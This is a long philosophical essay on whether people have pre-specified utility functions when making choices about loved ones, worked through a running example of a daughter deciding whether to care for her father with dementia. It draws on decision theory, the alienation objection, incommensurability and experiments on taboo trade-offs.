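# Utility functions fixed in advance and values worked out case by case, in choices about loved ones

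## What a utility function is and what it means to have specified one

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will follow. Its central device is the utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Decision Theory* describes as open to dispute, an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine what it chooses. The theory therefore takes the agent's values as an input and offers much less to an agent that has not yet settled them. Such an agent may still be able to act on a utility function, or it may have to work out what matters case by case.

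Choices about loved ones make the difficulty easy to see. Ana's father has early dementia and lives alone, and she works in another city. She must choose between moving in with him and keeping her job. If the illness advances slowly, he could manage for years with paid help and her visits. If it advances quickly, he may soon stop recognising her, and if she kept her job she would have missed the last stretch before that happened. Ana does not know how fast he will decline. She also cannot say how much that last stretch is worth to her compared with the work she would give up.

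### From a ranking to a number

Early theories assigned everyone the same values, so unsettled values were not a problem for them. Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory* that Blaise Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the logarithm of a person's total wealth, reasoning that extra money satisfies people less the more they have. Neither formula covers an outcome such as a father's last good year. The natural fix is to let each person maximise her own utility function, over outcomes of any kind. That function then has to be found, and Buchak doubts that people can discover it by introspection.

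The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the challenge from the ordinalists, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto who held that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. Someone who picks tea over coffee prefers tea, but her choice gives no meaning to the claim that she likes tea twice as much.

If the ordinalists were right that utilities express only a ranking, Ana could not use expected utility to decide whether to move in with her father. Suppose she ranks four outcomes, from best to worst, as keeping her job while he declines slowly, moving in while he declines slowly, moving in while he declines quickly, and keeping her job while he declines quickly. If their utilities are 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, and the chance of a slow decline is one half, moving in has an expected utility of 0.6 and keeping the job has 0.5. If the utilities are instead 1, 0.2, 0.1 and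 0, moving in has an expected utility of 0.15 and keeping the job still has 0.5, so the option with the higher expected utility changes even though her ranking is the same.

Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of his solution in 1944. It relies on preferences between gambles, which carry more information than preferences between certainties. We assign 1 to Ana's best outcome and 0 to her worst. We then ask her to imagine choosing between moving in with a slow decline for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with some probability and otherwise the worst. She would presumably take the gamble if that probability were 99 per cent and refuse it if it were 10 per cent. At some probability in between, she would be indifferent. If that probability is 70 per cent, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1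 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the certain outcome also gets 0.7. If her point of indifference for moving in with a quick decline is 50 per cent, that outcome gets 0.5.

The scale can also include an outcome better than the old best, such as a drug halting the disease. If Ana were indifferent between her former best outcome for certain and a 50–50 gamble between the drug working and the worst outcome, a working drug would have utility 2, because half of 2 is 1.

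The method works only if the agent's preferences are coherent, and von Neumann and Morgenstern stated the conditions for this as axioms. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Continuity requires that, if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse. Independence requires that, if she finds A at least as good as B, she also finds a given chance of A, with C otherwise, at least as good as the same chance of B, with C otherwise. In addition to these usual four, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* separately lists a fifth, that the agent cares only about the final probabilities and not about the number of stages in a gamble.

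Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies these conditions if and only if some utility function represents her preferences, meaning that she ranks gambles by their expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. They also proved that the function is unique except for its zero and its unit, which are arbitrary, as they are on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

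According to Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, anyone may still multiply all the utilities by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. Doubling Ana's four numbers and adding 1 gives 3, 2.4, 2 and 1. Moving in then scores 2.2 and keeping the job scores 2, so the ranking of the acts stays the same. Comparisons between differences also stay the same, since the gap between her best and second-best outcomes is one and a half times the gap between the second and the third on either scale. But the best outcome is worth twice the third on the old scale and only one and a half times the third on the new one. A claim that Ana values one outcome twice as much as another therefore has no meaning.

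The online essay *Pinpointing Utility* insists that utilities serve only for comparing options and averaging over risks, so 0.7 is not an amount of happiness or love. Utilities also belong to whole outcomes, and Ana cannot assume that a year with her father has a value she can detach from one outcome and add to another. But some of her answers commit her to others. Having given 0.7 and 0.5, she must also be indifferent between moving in when the decline is quick and a gamble with a five-in-seven chance of moving in when the decline is slow and otherwise the worst outcome. If she finds on reflection that she is not indifferent, she must revise one of her earlier answers or reject one of the axioms.

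Some people would not give such answers. A daughter who refused every gamble with any risk of the worst outcome would violate continuity, and the method would not produce a number for her. Ana is more likely to violate completeness, since she may have no ranking of some options.

### Acts, states and outcomes

The gambles above have known odds, as a coin toss does, but nobody has given Ana odds. In 1954, Leonard Savage built a theory for choices like hers, which Buchak explains using Savage's example of a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. The possible states of the world are that the egg is good and that it is rotten. An outcome is what the cook ends up with, and an act is a function from states to outcomes. Breaking the egg yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a ruined omelette if it is rotten. Ana's options are acts in the same sense.

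| | Her father declines slowly | Her father declines quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana moves in | Years together, career given up (0.7) | Career given up, last stretch shared (0.5) |
| Ana keeps her job | Career kept, visits to a father who knows her (1) | Career kept, last stretch missed (0) |

The expected utility of an act f is then the sum Σ p(Eᵢ)u(xᵢ), where p(Eᵢ) is the agent's probability for an event Eᵢ and u(xᵢ) is her utility for the outcome that f yields if that event occurs. Savage proved that an agent's preferences over acts, if they satisfy his axioms, determine both her probabilities and, up to the choice of zero and unit, her utilities. If p is Ana's probability of a slow decline, moving in has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.2p and keeping the job has an expected utility of p. She should move in if p is below 62.5 per cent and keep her job if it is above.

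An outcome, in Savage's sense, includes everything the agent cares about. If Ana once promised her mother that she would look after him, a broken promise belongs in the bottom row. Nobody can describe outcomes that completely, so in practice people decide using a simplified list, which Savage called a small world. His framework also needs states that do not depend on the act, but Ana's company might slow the disease. Pettigrew's version handles this by using the probability the agent gives each state, supposing she performs the act. Suppose Ana puts the chance of a slow decline at 60 per cent if she moves in and 40 per cent if she does not. Moving in then has an expected utility of 0.62, and keeping the job has 0.4.

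All of this improves the probabilities and the descriptions in the table. The utilities remain whatever Ana brings to it.

### Describing preferences and guiding a choice

The theory has two uses that are easy to confuse. One is to describe preferences that someone already has. An observer starts from the person's choices and works back to the utilities that would make sense of them, as in the gamble method. Buchak finds this use in psychology, where researchers want to predict behaviour, and in the philosophy of mind, where interpreters want to attribute beliefs and desires. The other use is to guide someone who is still deciding. Buchak divides the theory's normative use into this guidance and the assessment of a decision-maker from outside.

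An observer can describe Ana's choices with a utility function even if she has never heard of utility. The encyclopedia.com article *Decision Theory* presents expected utility as a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. On this account, rational people merely act as if they maximised it. The forum post *Against utility functions* proposes dropping the notion from human ethics because people who think they know their utility function draw bizarre conclusions from it. A commenter made a similar point to the article's, replying that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not assume an agent who checks each action against an explicit function. That is correct, but if the function only summarises Ana's preferences, she cannot consult it to find out what to prefer.

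In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg develop the distinction between description and guidance further. An observer can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. Similarly, a person whose preferences fit the axioms can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser, but the function in the theorem may not match her actual desires. They imagine a man whose strongest desire is to drink the whisky in front of him, but who pours it down the sink. He can still be represented as maximising expected utility, as long as his behaviour fits the desires of some possible puritan.

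Buchak draws a related distinction between two readings of the rule to maximise expected utility. On the narrow reading, an agent takes the utility function she has and maximises its expectation. On the wide reading, she only needs preferences that fit some utility function. Ana could satisfy the wide reading by moving in or by keeping her job, as long as her other preferences cohere with that choice. The narrow reading would give her a definite answer, but only if she already has a utility function.

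Unlike Meacham and Weisberg, *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* holds that the theorems supply the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility, because they derive the rule from modest constraints on preference. But those constraints concern how preferences fit together, so even a successful argument would leave Ana's choice open. In *Savage Revisited*, Shafer (1986) argued that Savage's argument relies heavily on assumptions that experiments had refuted. He was replying to a view, held by many, that evidence of ordinary choosers violating Savage's axioms was irrelevant because Savage was describing how people ought to choose. If Shafer is right, whether people come to a choice with their preferences already formed may matter to how they ought to choose, as well as to how they do choose.

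Buchak says a person can follow the rule even if she doesn't know her utility function, because her preferences between pairs of options reveal it. This helps Ana only if she has those preferences. Suppose someone asks her whether sharing her father's last lucid months, and giving up her career to do so, is as good as an even chance of her best or worst outcome. She may have an answer she has never noticed, or she may have none.

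### Four conditions a utility function can be in

It helps to separate four conditions, because people use the word "specified" loosely for several of them.

One way to specify a utility function is to list every outcome and give each a number. Ana can do this for a table with four cells, but not for everything that might happen to her and her father over ten years.

A utility function may instead be a rule for computing numbers when they are needed. Ana might hold that only her father's comfort counts, and measure it on a scale his doctor uses. She would have no list, but her rule would give a number for any outcome, including ones she had never thought of. Programmers would call the written list precomputed and the rule on-demand. They differ in when the work of calculation is done. Ana's rule fixes each number before she calculates it, just as the rules of multiplication fix the answer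 to 317 times 46 before anyone works it out.

A utility function may also be definite even though the agent does not yet know what it is. The forum post *5 Axioms of Decision Making* observes that a person may be unsure how she trades off her desires when her options satisfy several of them at once.

Finally, a utility function may not yet be definite, meaning that no fact about the agent fixes the missing values. *Pinpointing Utility* comes close to describing this condition in its closing pages, where the task becomes constructing a utility function for a system that does not currently have consistent preferences.

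A utility function is pre-specified if its values for all relevant outcomes are settled before the choice arises. The written list, the rule and the unknown function all meet this condition, although the agent cannot yet use the unknown function. A function that is not yet definite does not meet it.

Unknown and indefinite values are easy to confuse, because Ana cannot fill in the table in either case. One example is the cell in which she moves in and her father declines quickly. If slow and quick decline are equally likely and the other three numbers are as before, moving in is the better act if that cell is worth more than 0.3 and the worse act if it is worth less.

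Suppose the value is definite, say 0.5, but Ana has not found it. Then she can be wrong about it. She can assign some probability to its being 0.5 and some to its being 0.2. She can look for evidence in how she felt on earlier visits, or live with him for a month as a trial. If she keeps her job because she wrongly settled on 0.2, she has made a mistake by her own standards, even if she never learns of it.

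Now suppose the value is not definite, because nothing in Ana's feelings, past choices or readiness to gamble picks out one number. Pettigrew describes representing such a person with a set of utility functions, where only the features common to the whole set count as true of her. Ana's set might contain a function for every value from 0.2 to 0.6. All of them rank sharing the last stretch above missing it, but moving is the better choice on only some of them. Assigning probabilities to the values in that range would misdescribe her, because each probability would be the chance that a given value is the right one, and none is. The trial month might also help create a firm value instead of revealing one she already had. Pettigrew adds that an agent with a set of functions needs a new decision rule. For instance, a rule could permit any act that is best on at least one function, or only acts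 that are best on all of them, but he says each such rule faces difficulties.

The distinction between unknown and indefinite values does not depend on any one view of what utilities are. Pettigrew calls himself a realist, meaning that he takes utilities to be more basic than preferences, partly because people deliberate by thinking about what they value and form preferences from that. Constructivists take preferences as basic and derive utilities from them. For a realist, Ana's value is unknown if her desire has a strength she has not gauged, and indefinite if it has no particular strength. For a constructivist, her value is unknown if there are gambles she would accept or refuse but has never considered, and indefinite if nothing about her yet determines how she would respond to them.

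This is why it matters so much which of the two conditions Ana is in. Someone who thinks hard about each case as it arises may be applying a rule she already has or discovering a value she already holds. Either way, her utility function was fixed in advance, and thinking case by case is just how she finds out how it ranks her options. But she may instead be forming a value that did not exist before, in which case she had no such function beforehand.

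### Three answers to test

Ana could specify her utility function before the next crisis by answering the gamble questions, filling in every cell and then acting on the result of the calculation. This is appealing because she would answer calmly, and a brother or a friend could check her answers for consistency. The questions may reveal her values if those values are definite. If they aren't, she may still give a number, but it might depend as much on how the question was asked as on anything she cares about.

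Ana could also treat her own utilities as something she is uncertain about, like the speed of the disease. She would assign probabilities to different hypotheses about what she values, then either choose the act that does best on average or look for more evidence. The averaging is straightforward when the hypotheses differ over one cell and agree on the best and worst outcomes. It is harder when they also disagree about those outcomes, because each function's zero and unit are arbitrary and the theorem provides no common scale. The approach also assumes that there is already a fact about what she values, so it fits poorly when her values are not yet definite.

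Or she could construct her values by reasoning. She would think about what she owes her father, what he would have asked of her while he still could, and how her situation compares with others she has judged. She would then reach a judgement that she did not hold in any form before. A defender of this answer has to explain what makes such reasoning good or bad if there is no prior value for it to match. The answer is still compatible with the theorem. Once Ana has reasoned her way to settled preferences, they may well satisfy the axioms, and an observer could write down a utility function that fits them. Ana could use that function in later choices, but she could not have used it to make this one.

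## Why loved ones are said not to fit a table of values

Ana can fill in her table only if it makes sense to put a number on her father's last lucid months. Some philosophers deny that it does, and others think a loving daughter would not use the number even if she had it. They disagree about whether it is wrong to consult a table while choosing, whether someone who loves another person can have the settled values a table records, and whether a table could even describe how such a person chooses. An argument against the table on one of these points need not support the others.

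### One thought too many

Bernard Williams imagined a man who can rescue either his wife or a stranger. If the man thinks that she is his wife and also that morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has, in Williams's view, "one thought too many". The argument assumes that loving someone involves acting directly for her sake. A man who first consults a principle acts for his wife's sake only because the principle allows it, and that is not the motive she could have hoped for. Consulting a utility function would be no better, since he would then save her because the table gave her the higher value.

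*The Alienation Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, presents this objection as one against impersonal theories that put a desire for the greater good above every other motive. Ana's utility function need not do that, because she can rank her father's comfort above that of any number of strangers. But the objection that a calculation comes between her and her father still applies.

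*Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (Railton, 1984) describes a husband, John, who takes wonderful care of his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John explains that people should help others when they are well placed to do so, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone, and that his affection for her makes helping no great burden. Railton thinks Anne might justifiably be hurt, because John regards her, and even his own affection, from a distance. Giving closeness more weight in John's reasoning would not help, because he would still look at Anne in the same way.

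Railton nevertheless defends consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. He separates a standard for judging acts from a method of deciding how to act. On what he calls the subjective version, an agent who faces a choice should always try to work out which act would do the most good. On the objective version, the right act is whichever one would in fact do the most good, and how she should think in order to perform it is an open question. A tennis player obsessed with winning may win more often once he becomes absorbed in the game for its own sake. He would drop the new attitude if it made him play worse, but he does not think about that during a rally.

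In Railton's other example of a marriage, Juan looks after Linda because he loves her, and says so. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help, Juan answers that the world is better when people can have relationships like his. Juan does not usually act in order to do what is right, but Railton says his motives meet a counterfactual condition, because he would try to live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. The husband in Williams's example could be like Juan and dive in to save his wife without thinking about whether it is permitted. Railton accepts that a habit of acting at once will sometimes produce a worse act than deliberation would have, and he counts such an act as wrong even when the habit is the best one to have.

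Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that the problem is not confined to motives, because the conditions on which someone maintains a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Suppose Ana visits her father out of affection but would stop as soon as her visits ceased to do more good than anything else she could do. He could reasonably mind this even if she never thought about it. Railton answers that almost every commitment has conditions. Nobody could be devoted to both a spouse and a child if devotion had to override everything else. Anyone who objects to Juan's conditions must show that they would destroy his marriage.

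Railton seems right that some conditions are harmless, but Cocking and Oakley have a point about this one, which would make Ana's father compete with everyone else in the world for her visits. A utility function that reflected her own concern for him would impose no such condition. Ana also has more reason to deliberate than the husband in the rescue case. He has seconds and knows what his wife needs, while Ana has weeks and does not know what would be best for her father or herself. Thinking about what matters is not one thought too many when someone is unsure how to care for a loved one. Railton notes that strong affection can stop people seeing what a loved one needs, as when a spouse becomes overprotective, and that some distance can then be part of caring.

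### Refusing to name a price

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines a billionaire offering her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a real friend would refuse indignantly and would believe that friendship and money are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang calls such goods incomparable, a word Raz uses interchangeably with "incommensurable", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*.

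In Chang's reconstruction, Raz argues that social conventions determine what friendship is, and that they require friends to refuse money for a friendship and to resent the suggestion. These responses express a high regard for the friendship, so some belief about the relative merits of friendship and money must lie behind them. The belief cannot be that the friendship is worth less than the money or the same, since neither would express high regard. It also cannot be that the friendship is worth more, because then people would happily pay for a new friend, and they are unwilling to. The only remaining belief is that the two are incommensurable. Raz concludes that nobody can be a friend without this belief, and that for friends the belief is true. On his view, someone who says that money matters more to him than friends is not mistaken, but he is incapable of friendship.

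Raz applied this only to direct exchanges. Many people leave friends behind to take a better-paid job far away, and nobody is indignant. He thought that companionship is not for sale but competes legitimately with work and other parts of life, although some ways of balancing them show a lack of loyalty. Ana would not be selling her father by keeping her job, so her two options could be comparable even if Raz is right about the billionaire.

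Chang thinks he is wrong about the billionaire as well. She judges her friendship with Eve to be worth more than a dollar, and she cannot see how that makes her unfit to be a friend. Someone willing to sell a friend for a dollar does not understand friendship, but someone who decides after reading some philosophy that friendship and money are comparable still has the same friends. If friendship is incommensurable with money, then money is also incommensurable with friendship, so believing this cannot express a higher regard for either one. Chang suspects that people who call a friendship incomparable mean that it is incomparably better, as they might when they call a great pianist's performance incomparable.

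Chang also rejects Raz's reason for ruling out the belief that friendship is worth more than money. A person might most want to avoid any outright exchange of friendship for money, and after that prefer having a friend to having money. That person would refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one. Raz conceded that this ranking fits people's choices but denied that it captures how they value their friends. Chang replies that people may seem unwilling to buy friends only because nobody can. A lonely man with a yacht would do well to give it up if God offered him a shared history with a friend in return.

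Chang's replies defeat the claim that friends must hold a particular belief about comparability. They don't dispute the refusal itself, which she explains in her own way. She calls one good emphatically better than another if it is better and would stay better no matter how much the other improved. Her friendship with Eve is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is worth more and adding further millions would never change that. She doesn't extend this to every friendship. She thinks a million dollars would be worth more than her friendship with her butcher, with whom she exchanges slightly forced pleasantries.

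A utility function can represent a friendship that no sum of money could outweigh. Suppose the friendship adds 10 to someone's utility and m million dollars add 4m/(m + 1), whether or not she keeps the friend. The first million adds 2, and no sum adds as much as 4, so she would refuse any offer for the friendship. Bernoulli's logarithm would not work here, because it rises without limit and a large enough sum would outweigh the friendship.

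Suppose someone offers her a posting abroad with a 1 per cent chance of ending the friendship. The risk lowers her expected utility by 0.1, and about 26,000 dollars would make up for it. She would have to violate continuity to refuse every sum of money for every risk to the friendship, however small the risk.

### What choices about money and risk imply

The best evidence for Raz's critics is that hardly anyone refuses every such risk. Even on Raz's account, people who would never take cash to let someone die will spend only a limited amount to save a sailor in a sunken submarine. Workers who would not accept a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen accept higher wages for jobs that involve it. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that economists regard such trade-offs as unavoidable because resources are scarce.

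The argument from implied prices builds on cases like these. Everyone has limited time and money, so people sometimes decline to spend more on protecting those they love. Declining suggests that the extra protection was worth less to them than the time or money it required. An observer who knows that amount and the size of the risk can then calculate the rate at which the person trades time or money for a loved one's safety, even if the person says love is beyond price. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) acknowledge this in a footnote to *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, warning that people's choices may contradict a community's declaration that some value is infinite.

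Suppose a night carer would cost Ana 200 dollars and reduce the chance that her father has a fatal fall that night by 1 in 10,000. If she declines, an economist can infer that she values preventing his death at less than 2 million dollars. But if she also pays 50 dollars for a smoke alarm that reduces his chance of dying in a fire by 1 in 100,000, the economist would infer a value of at least 5 million dollars, so no single value fits both choices.

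Ana's two choices don't settle which rate is hers, even if the economist says she has been inconsistent and should pick one. Ana might also explain that her father hates having strangers in the house at night, in which case her choice about the carer was not only between money and risk. Nor does a rate inferred from small risks tell us what someone would accept for a certain loss. The woman who wanted 26,000 dollars for a 1 per cent risk to her friendship appears to value it at 2.6 million, yet she would not give it up for any sum. The argument therefore shows that people sometimes trade off their loved ones' interests against money, but not that they had a definite rate of exchange before they chose, whether or not they were aware of it.

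### How people judge someone who weighs a life against money

Ana might find it repellent to set a rate in advance. Fiske and Tetlock, in *Taboo Trade-offs*, observe that people find it morally offensive as well as confusing to be asked to estimate the monetary worth of their children or of acts of friendship. Tetlock and Kristel's team tested a related hypothesis, taken partly from Raz, that weighing something sacred against money damages a person's standing, and that the damage grows the longer she considers the trade.

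In one experiment, 127 undergraduates, recruited mainly to compare political groups, judged various transactions. Some were routine, such as paying someone to clean a house, and others were illegal or contentious, such as buying votes, body organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 2.68 at the routine trades and 4.48 at the others, though libertarians showed little outrage even at the contentious ones. This fits Raz's claim that social conventions determine what people may put a price on. However, the students were not asked about selling their own friends, and nothing suggests that the libertarians had no friends.

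Another experiment tested deliberation more directly. Each of 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages care at a hospital. In half of the versions, Robert could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old. The researchers also varied whether Robert saved Johnny, and whether he found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time. They combined participants' ratings of the decision into an outrage score, again from 1 to 7.

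| Robert's choice | Quick and easy decision | Slow and difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or money: saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or money: spends the money elsewhere | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Johnny or another boy: saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

When Robert had to choose between saving Johnny's life and saving money, participants were angrier at him if he deliberated for a long time, even if he ended up saving Johnny. When he had to choose between two boys' lives, they thought better of him for taking his time, whichever boy he saved. They most wanted to punish him when he deliberated for a long time over Johnny's life and then spent the money elsewhere.

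Tetlock and colleagues think these results support the idea that comparing money with something sacred is itself corrupting. But there is a simpler explanation. If Robert struggles to choose between Johnny and new equipment, participants may infer that he thinks the two are nearly equal in value, and they may be angry because they think Johnny's life is worth far more. They would then be making the comparison themselves and blaming Robert for getting it wrong. When the choice is between two boys, deciding quickly suggests that he didn't care much about the one he let die. The study's design also makes it impossible to separate the effect of the time Robert took from the effect of the difficulty he felt, because in every version where he decided slowly, he also found the decision hard.

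The participants were strangers judging an administrator, not people choosing for someone they loved. At most, the results show that people penalise someone who openly weighs a life against money, not that this person has no ranking. They also suggest that comparison itself is not taboo, because participants approved of careful thought about which boy to save. Tetlock reports that people often accept even a taboo trade-off once someone describes it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred things. Ana's relatives might be appalled if she weighed the night carer against her savings, but sympathetic if she weighed the same 200 dollars against her daughter's medicine.

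### Love as something an act expresses

Elizabeth Anderson's objection to the table does not depend on money. In her theory, to call something good is to say that it is rational to value it, and people value things in different ways, including love, respect and awe. Each way of valuing has its own standards for how to feel, deliberate and act. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* gives the example of parents, whose love involves pride when their children achieve something and alarm when they are in danger. In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, Anderson therefore treats the value of states of affairs as extrinsic. A state of affairs in which Ana's father is comfortable matters because he matters, and Ana's act is rational if it adequately expresses how she values him.

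Suppose Ana visits her father every week out of love, while another daughter visits hers just as often to protect her inheritance. The fathers are equally comfortable, and neither can tell why his daughter comes. A table that records only the fathers' comfort and the daughters' time would give both cases the same number. On Anderson's view, the most important difference between the cases is why each daughter visits.

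Anderson also argues that such goods are incommensurable. A mother and a friend are proper objects of loves that differ in kind, not in strength. Each has a status that determines what others owe her, rather than a weight to add up. Asking whether a mother's life or a friendship has more value overall therefore has no practical point, and Anderson holds that a value judgement with no practical point is neither true nor false.

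Chang answers that comparisons which seem silly in the abstract often have a point in a particular choice. Comparing doggerel with subway graffiti seems silly, for example, until both are entered in a youth art competition. *What Money Can't Buy* similarly argues that anyone who can explain why she is comparing two things can justify a judgement between them. Ana can explain why she is comparing her options. Chang adds that a comparison needs no common unit and does not commit anyone to maximising anything, since one option can be better than another because it better fulfils a duty. These replies count against the claim of incommensurability, but not against the claim that acts matter for what they express.

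A defender of outcomes can try to accommodate that claim too. *Value and Friendship* (2014) answers T. M. Scanlon's objection that if value lay in states of affairs, a person should be willing to betray one friend to promote more friendships among other people. It replies that a friend's good has more value for a person than a stranger's does, and that the attitudes that make up friendship have less value than the people they are directed at. Betrayal harms someone whose good counts heavily for the betrayer, and would mostly produce attitudes among strangers, which count for less. This is a good answer to Scanlon's case, but it does not distinguish the two daughters, whose fathers fare equally well. To do that, the defender would have to include the meaning of a visit in the description of its outcome, which raises further difficulties.

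Anderson's view also leaves Ana with a problem. She may accept that she should give her father what she owes him as his daughter, and still not know whether that includes giving up her career. If what she owes has no weight, it is hard to see how she could decide that one sacrifice is reasonable and another too great.

### Why a better copy would not do

If Ana loves her father because he is funny and patient, then a stranger with the same qualities would seem to give her the same reason for love. A funnier, more patient stranger would seem to give her a stronger reason, so she should be willing to exchange her father for him. No loving daughter would do this, so something in the reasoning must be wrong. Dementia makes the problem worse, because it may take away the qualities that were supposed to justify her love.

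In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Harry Frankfurt held that the beloved becomes valuable to people because they love him, not that they love him because they have recognised some value in him. Ana loves this particular man, so even a perfect copy would not be the object of her love. Niko Kolodny, in *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), also held that qualities are the wrong kind of reason for love, but he argued that love does have reasons. Ana's reason for loving her father is that he is her father and that they share a history. She has no such reason to love the stranger, though his own daughter may have a good one.

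Sam Shpall discusses both philosophers in *A Tripartite Theory of Love*, in the Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy (2018). One of his examples is close to Ana's situation. Nancy's baby daughter, Alicia, has an untreatable disease that will destroy most of her brain function and kill her within a few years. Nancy commits herself to Alicia with renewed vigour, though Alicia can return little of her affection. Frankfurt and Kolodny can both explain Nancy's love, which is hard to explain if love rests on a person's qualities. But Shpall thinks qualities still matter. He defines love as devotion that makes the lover vulnerable and expresses liking, and in another of his examples a son enjoys his mother's personality and also cares about her for her own sake.

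If Ana stopped caring about her father, Frankfurt and Kolodny would disagree about whether she was missing something. For Frankfurt, her father's special value to her would disappear along with her love, so she would not be overlooking any independent value. For Kolodny, she would be failing to respond to a reason she still had. Kolodny can better explain why people find it troubling when a parent feels nothing for a child, whereas Frankfurt would have to appeal to morality or to the parent's other concerns. But Kolodny's account requires a relationship wherever there is love, and Shpall questions this with the case of a writer who gives up everything else for his book.

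Either answer rules out the exchange, as does a utility function that assigns value to particular people. Outcomes include whatever Ana cares about, so she can give a higher number to her father's being cared for than to the care of a man exactly like him. The replaceability argument is a problem only for a rule that computes utilities from a person's qualities alone.

The two answers also bear on whether Ana's values are settled before she chooses. Frankfurt thought that people cannot love or stop loving at will, so Ana may have to find out how much she cares. If Kolodny is right, she may also have to find out how strong a reason her history with her father gives her. Either way, her value could be definite even if she doesn't yet know it. But neither theory implies that her love, or her reason, is strong enough to settle every conflict with her career. She could be sure that nobody could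 replace her father and still have no answer about whether to move in with him.

### Using a table, having one and being describable by one

Williams's objection applies to using a table at the moment of choice. It does not show that the husband has no utility function, and Railton's Juan illustrates how someone could keep a standard in the background and seldom think about it. Cocking and Oakley extend the objection to having certain utility functions, those that would make a relationship depend on its contribution to the total good. The experiments on Robert, like Williams's objection, concern use, since his judges objected to how he reached his decision even when they agreed with it.

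Anderson's objection goes further than the replaceability argument, which counts only against tables that list a person's qualities and leave out the person. If the value of Ana's father is a status and not a weight, Ana has no strengths of value to record in a table and should not look for any. But an observer could still fit a utility function to her choices if they are coherent and the list of outcomes includes what her acts express.

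Of the four arguments, only Raz's would prevent an observer from describing someone with a utility function. If a friend has no ranking of her friendship and a sum of money, her preferences are incomplete and no single function represents them. Chang's replies make the argument doubtful for friendship and money, and Raz himself did not extend it to someone who takes a job far away. Ana may still have a gap in her preferences, but if so, it is because nothing about her settles how her father's last lucid months compare with her work, not because loving him requires her not to compare them.

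## Options that cannot be ranked, and whether an agent without a ranking loses by it

Suppose Ana has now compared moving in with her father with keeping her job, and she prefers neither. A friend concludes that the two are equally good for her and tells her to toss a coin. The next day her employer offers her a raise of 1,000 dollars a year. She would rather have the job with the raise than without it, but she still doesn't prefer the better-paid job to moving in.

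If moving in and the job at its old salary had been equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, so the raise would have settled the choice in favor of the job. It didn't, so they were not equal. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Someone who prefers neither of two options may be indifferent between them, which satisfies completeness, or have a preferential gap, which violates it.

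In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley illustrates the difference between being indifferent and lacking a ranking. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if a dollar is added to the egg.

A person can care about two different things and still have no gap in her ranking. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes a shopper offered either 3 apples and 4 oranges or 1 apple and 7 oranges. If she is sure of the rates at which she would trade apples for oranges, she can rank the two bundles or find them equal. She has a gap only if she prefers neither bundle and would still prefer neither after a small improvement to one of them. Ana could likewise have had a ranking, even though she cares about both her father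 and her work.

The argument also assumes transitivity. Someone convinced that preferences must be complete could instead conclude that Ana is indifferent between moving in and either version of the job, and that her indifference is therefore not transitive. People can have such preferences. A coffee drinker may be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and yet prefer three lumps to one. But that explanation doesn't fit Ana, who can tell living with her father from going to the office.

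van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out exactly which conditions of rationality the argument needs in order to reveal incompleteness. They conclude that it need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably does so only if the person's preferences are complete. This fits Ana's case. If she has a gap and her preferences are transitive, she can still choose moving in or the job with the raise, since she prefers nothing to either.

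### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

The simplest explanation of Ana's gap is that one option is better for her and she doesn't know which. Suppose the job is worth 0.5 to her, the raise would make it 0.51, and moving in is worth either 0.3 or 0.7, which she considers equally likely. The raise then leaves her just as unsure which option is better. But moving in is worth 0.5 on average, so if she chose by the average, she would have been indifferent before the raise and would prefer the job after it. Ignorance therefore explains why she cannot say which option is better, but not why she has no preference, unless she also has no definite probabilities or refuses to average.

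Ruth Chang gives another reason to doubt this explanation in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). Someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may like neither better, even after the coffee is made slightly more fragrant. She does not seem to be missing any fact about her own taste.

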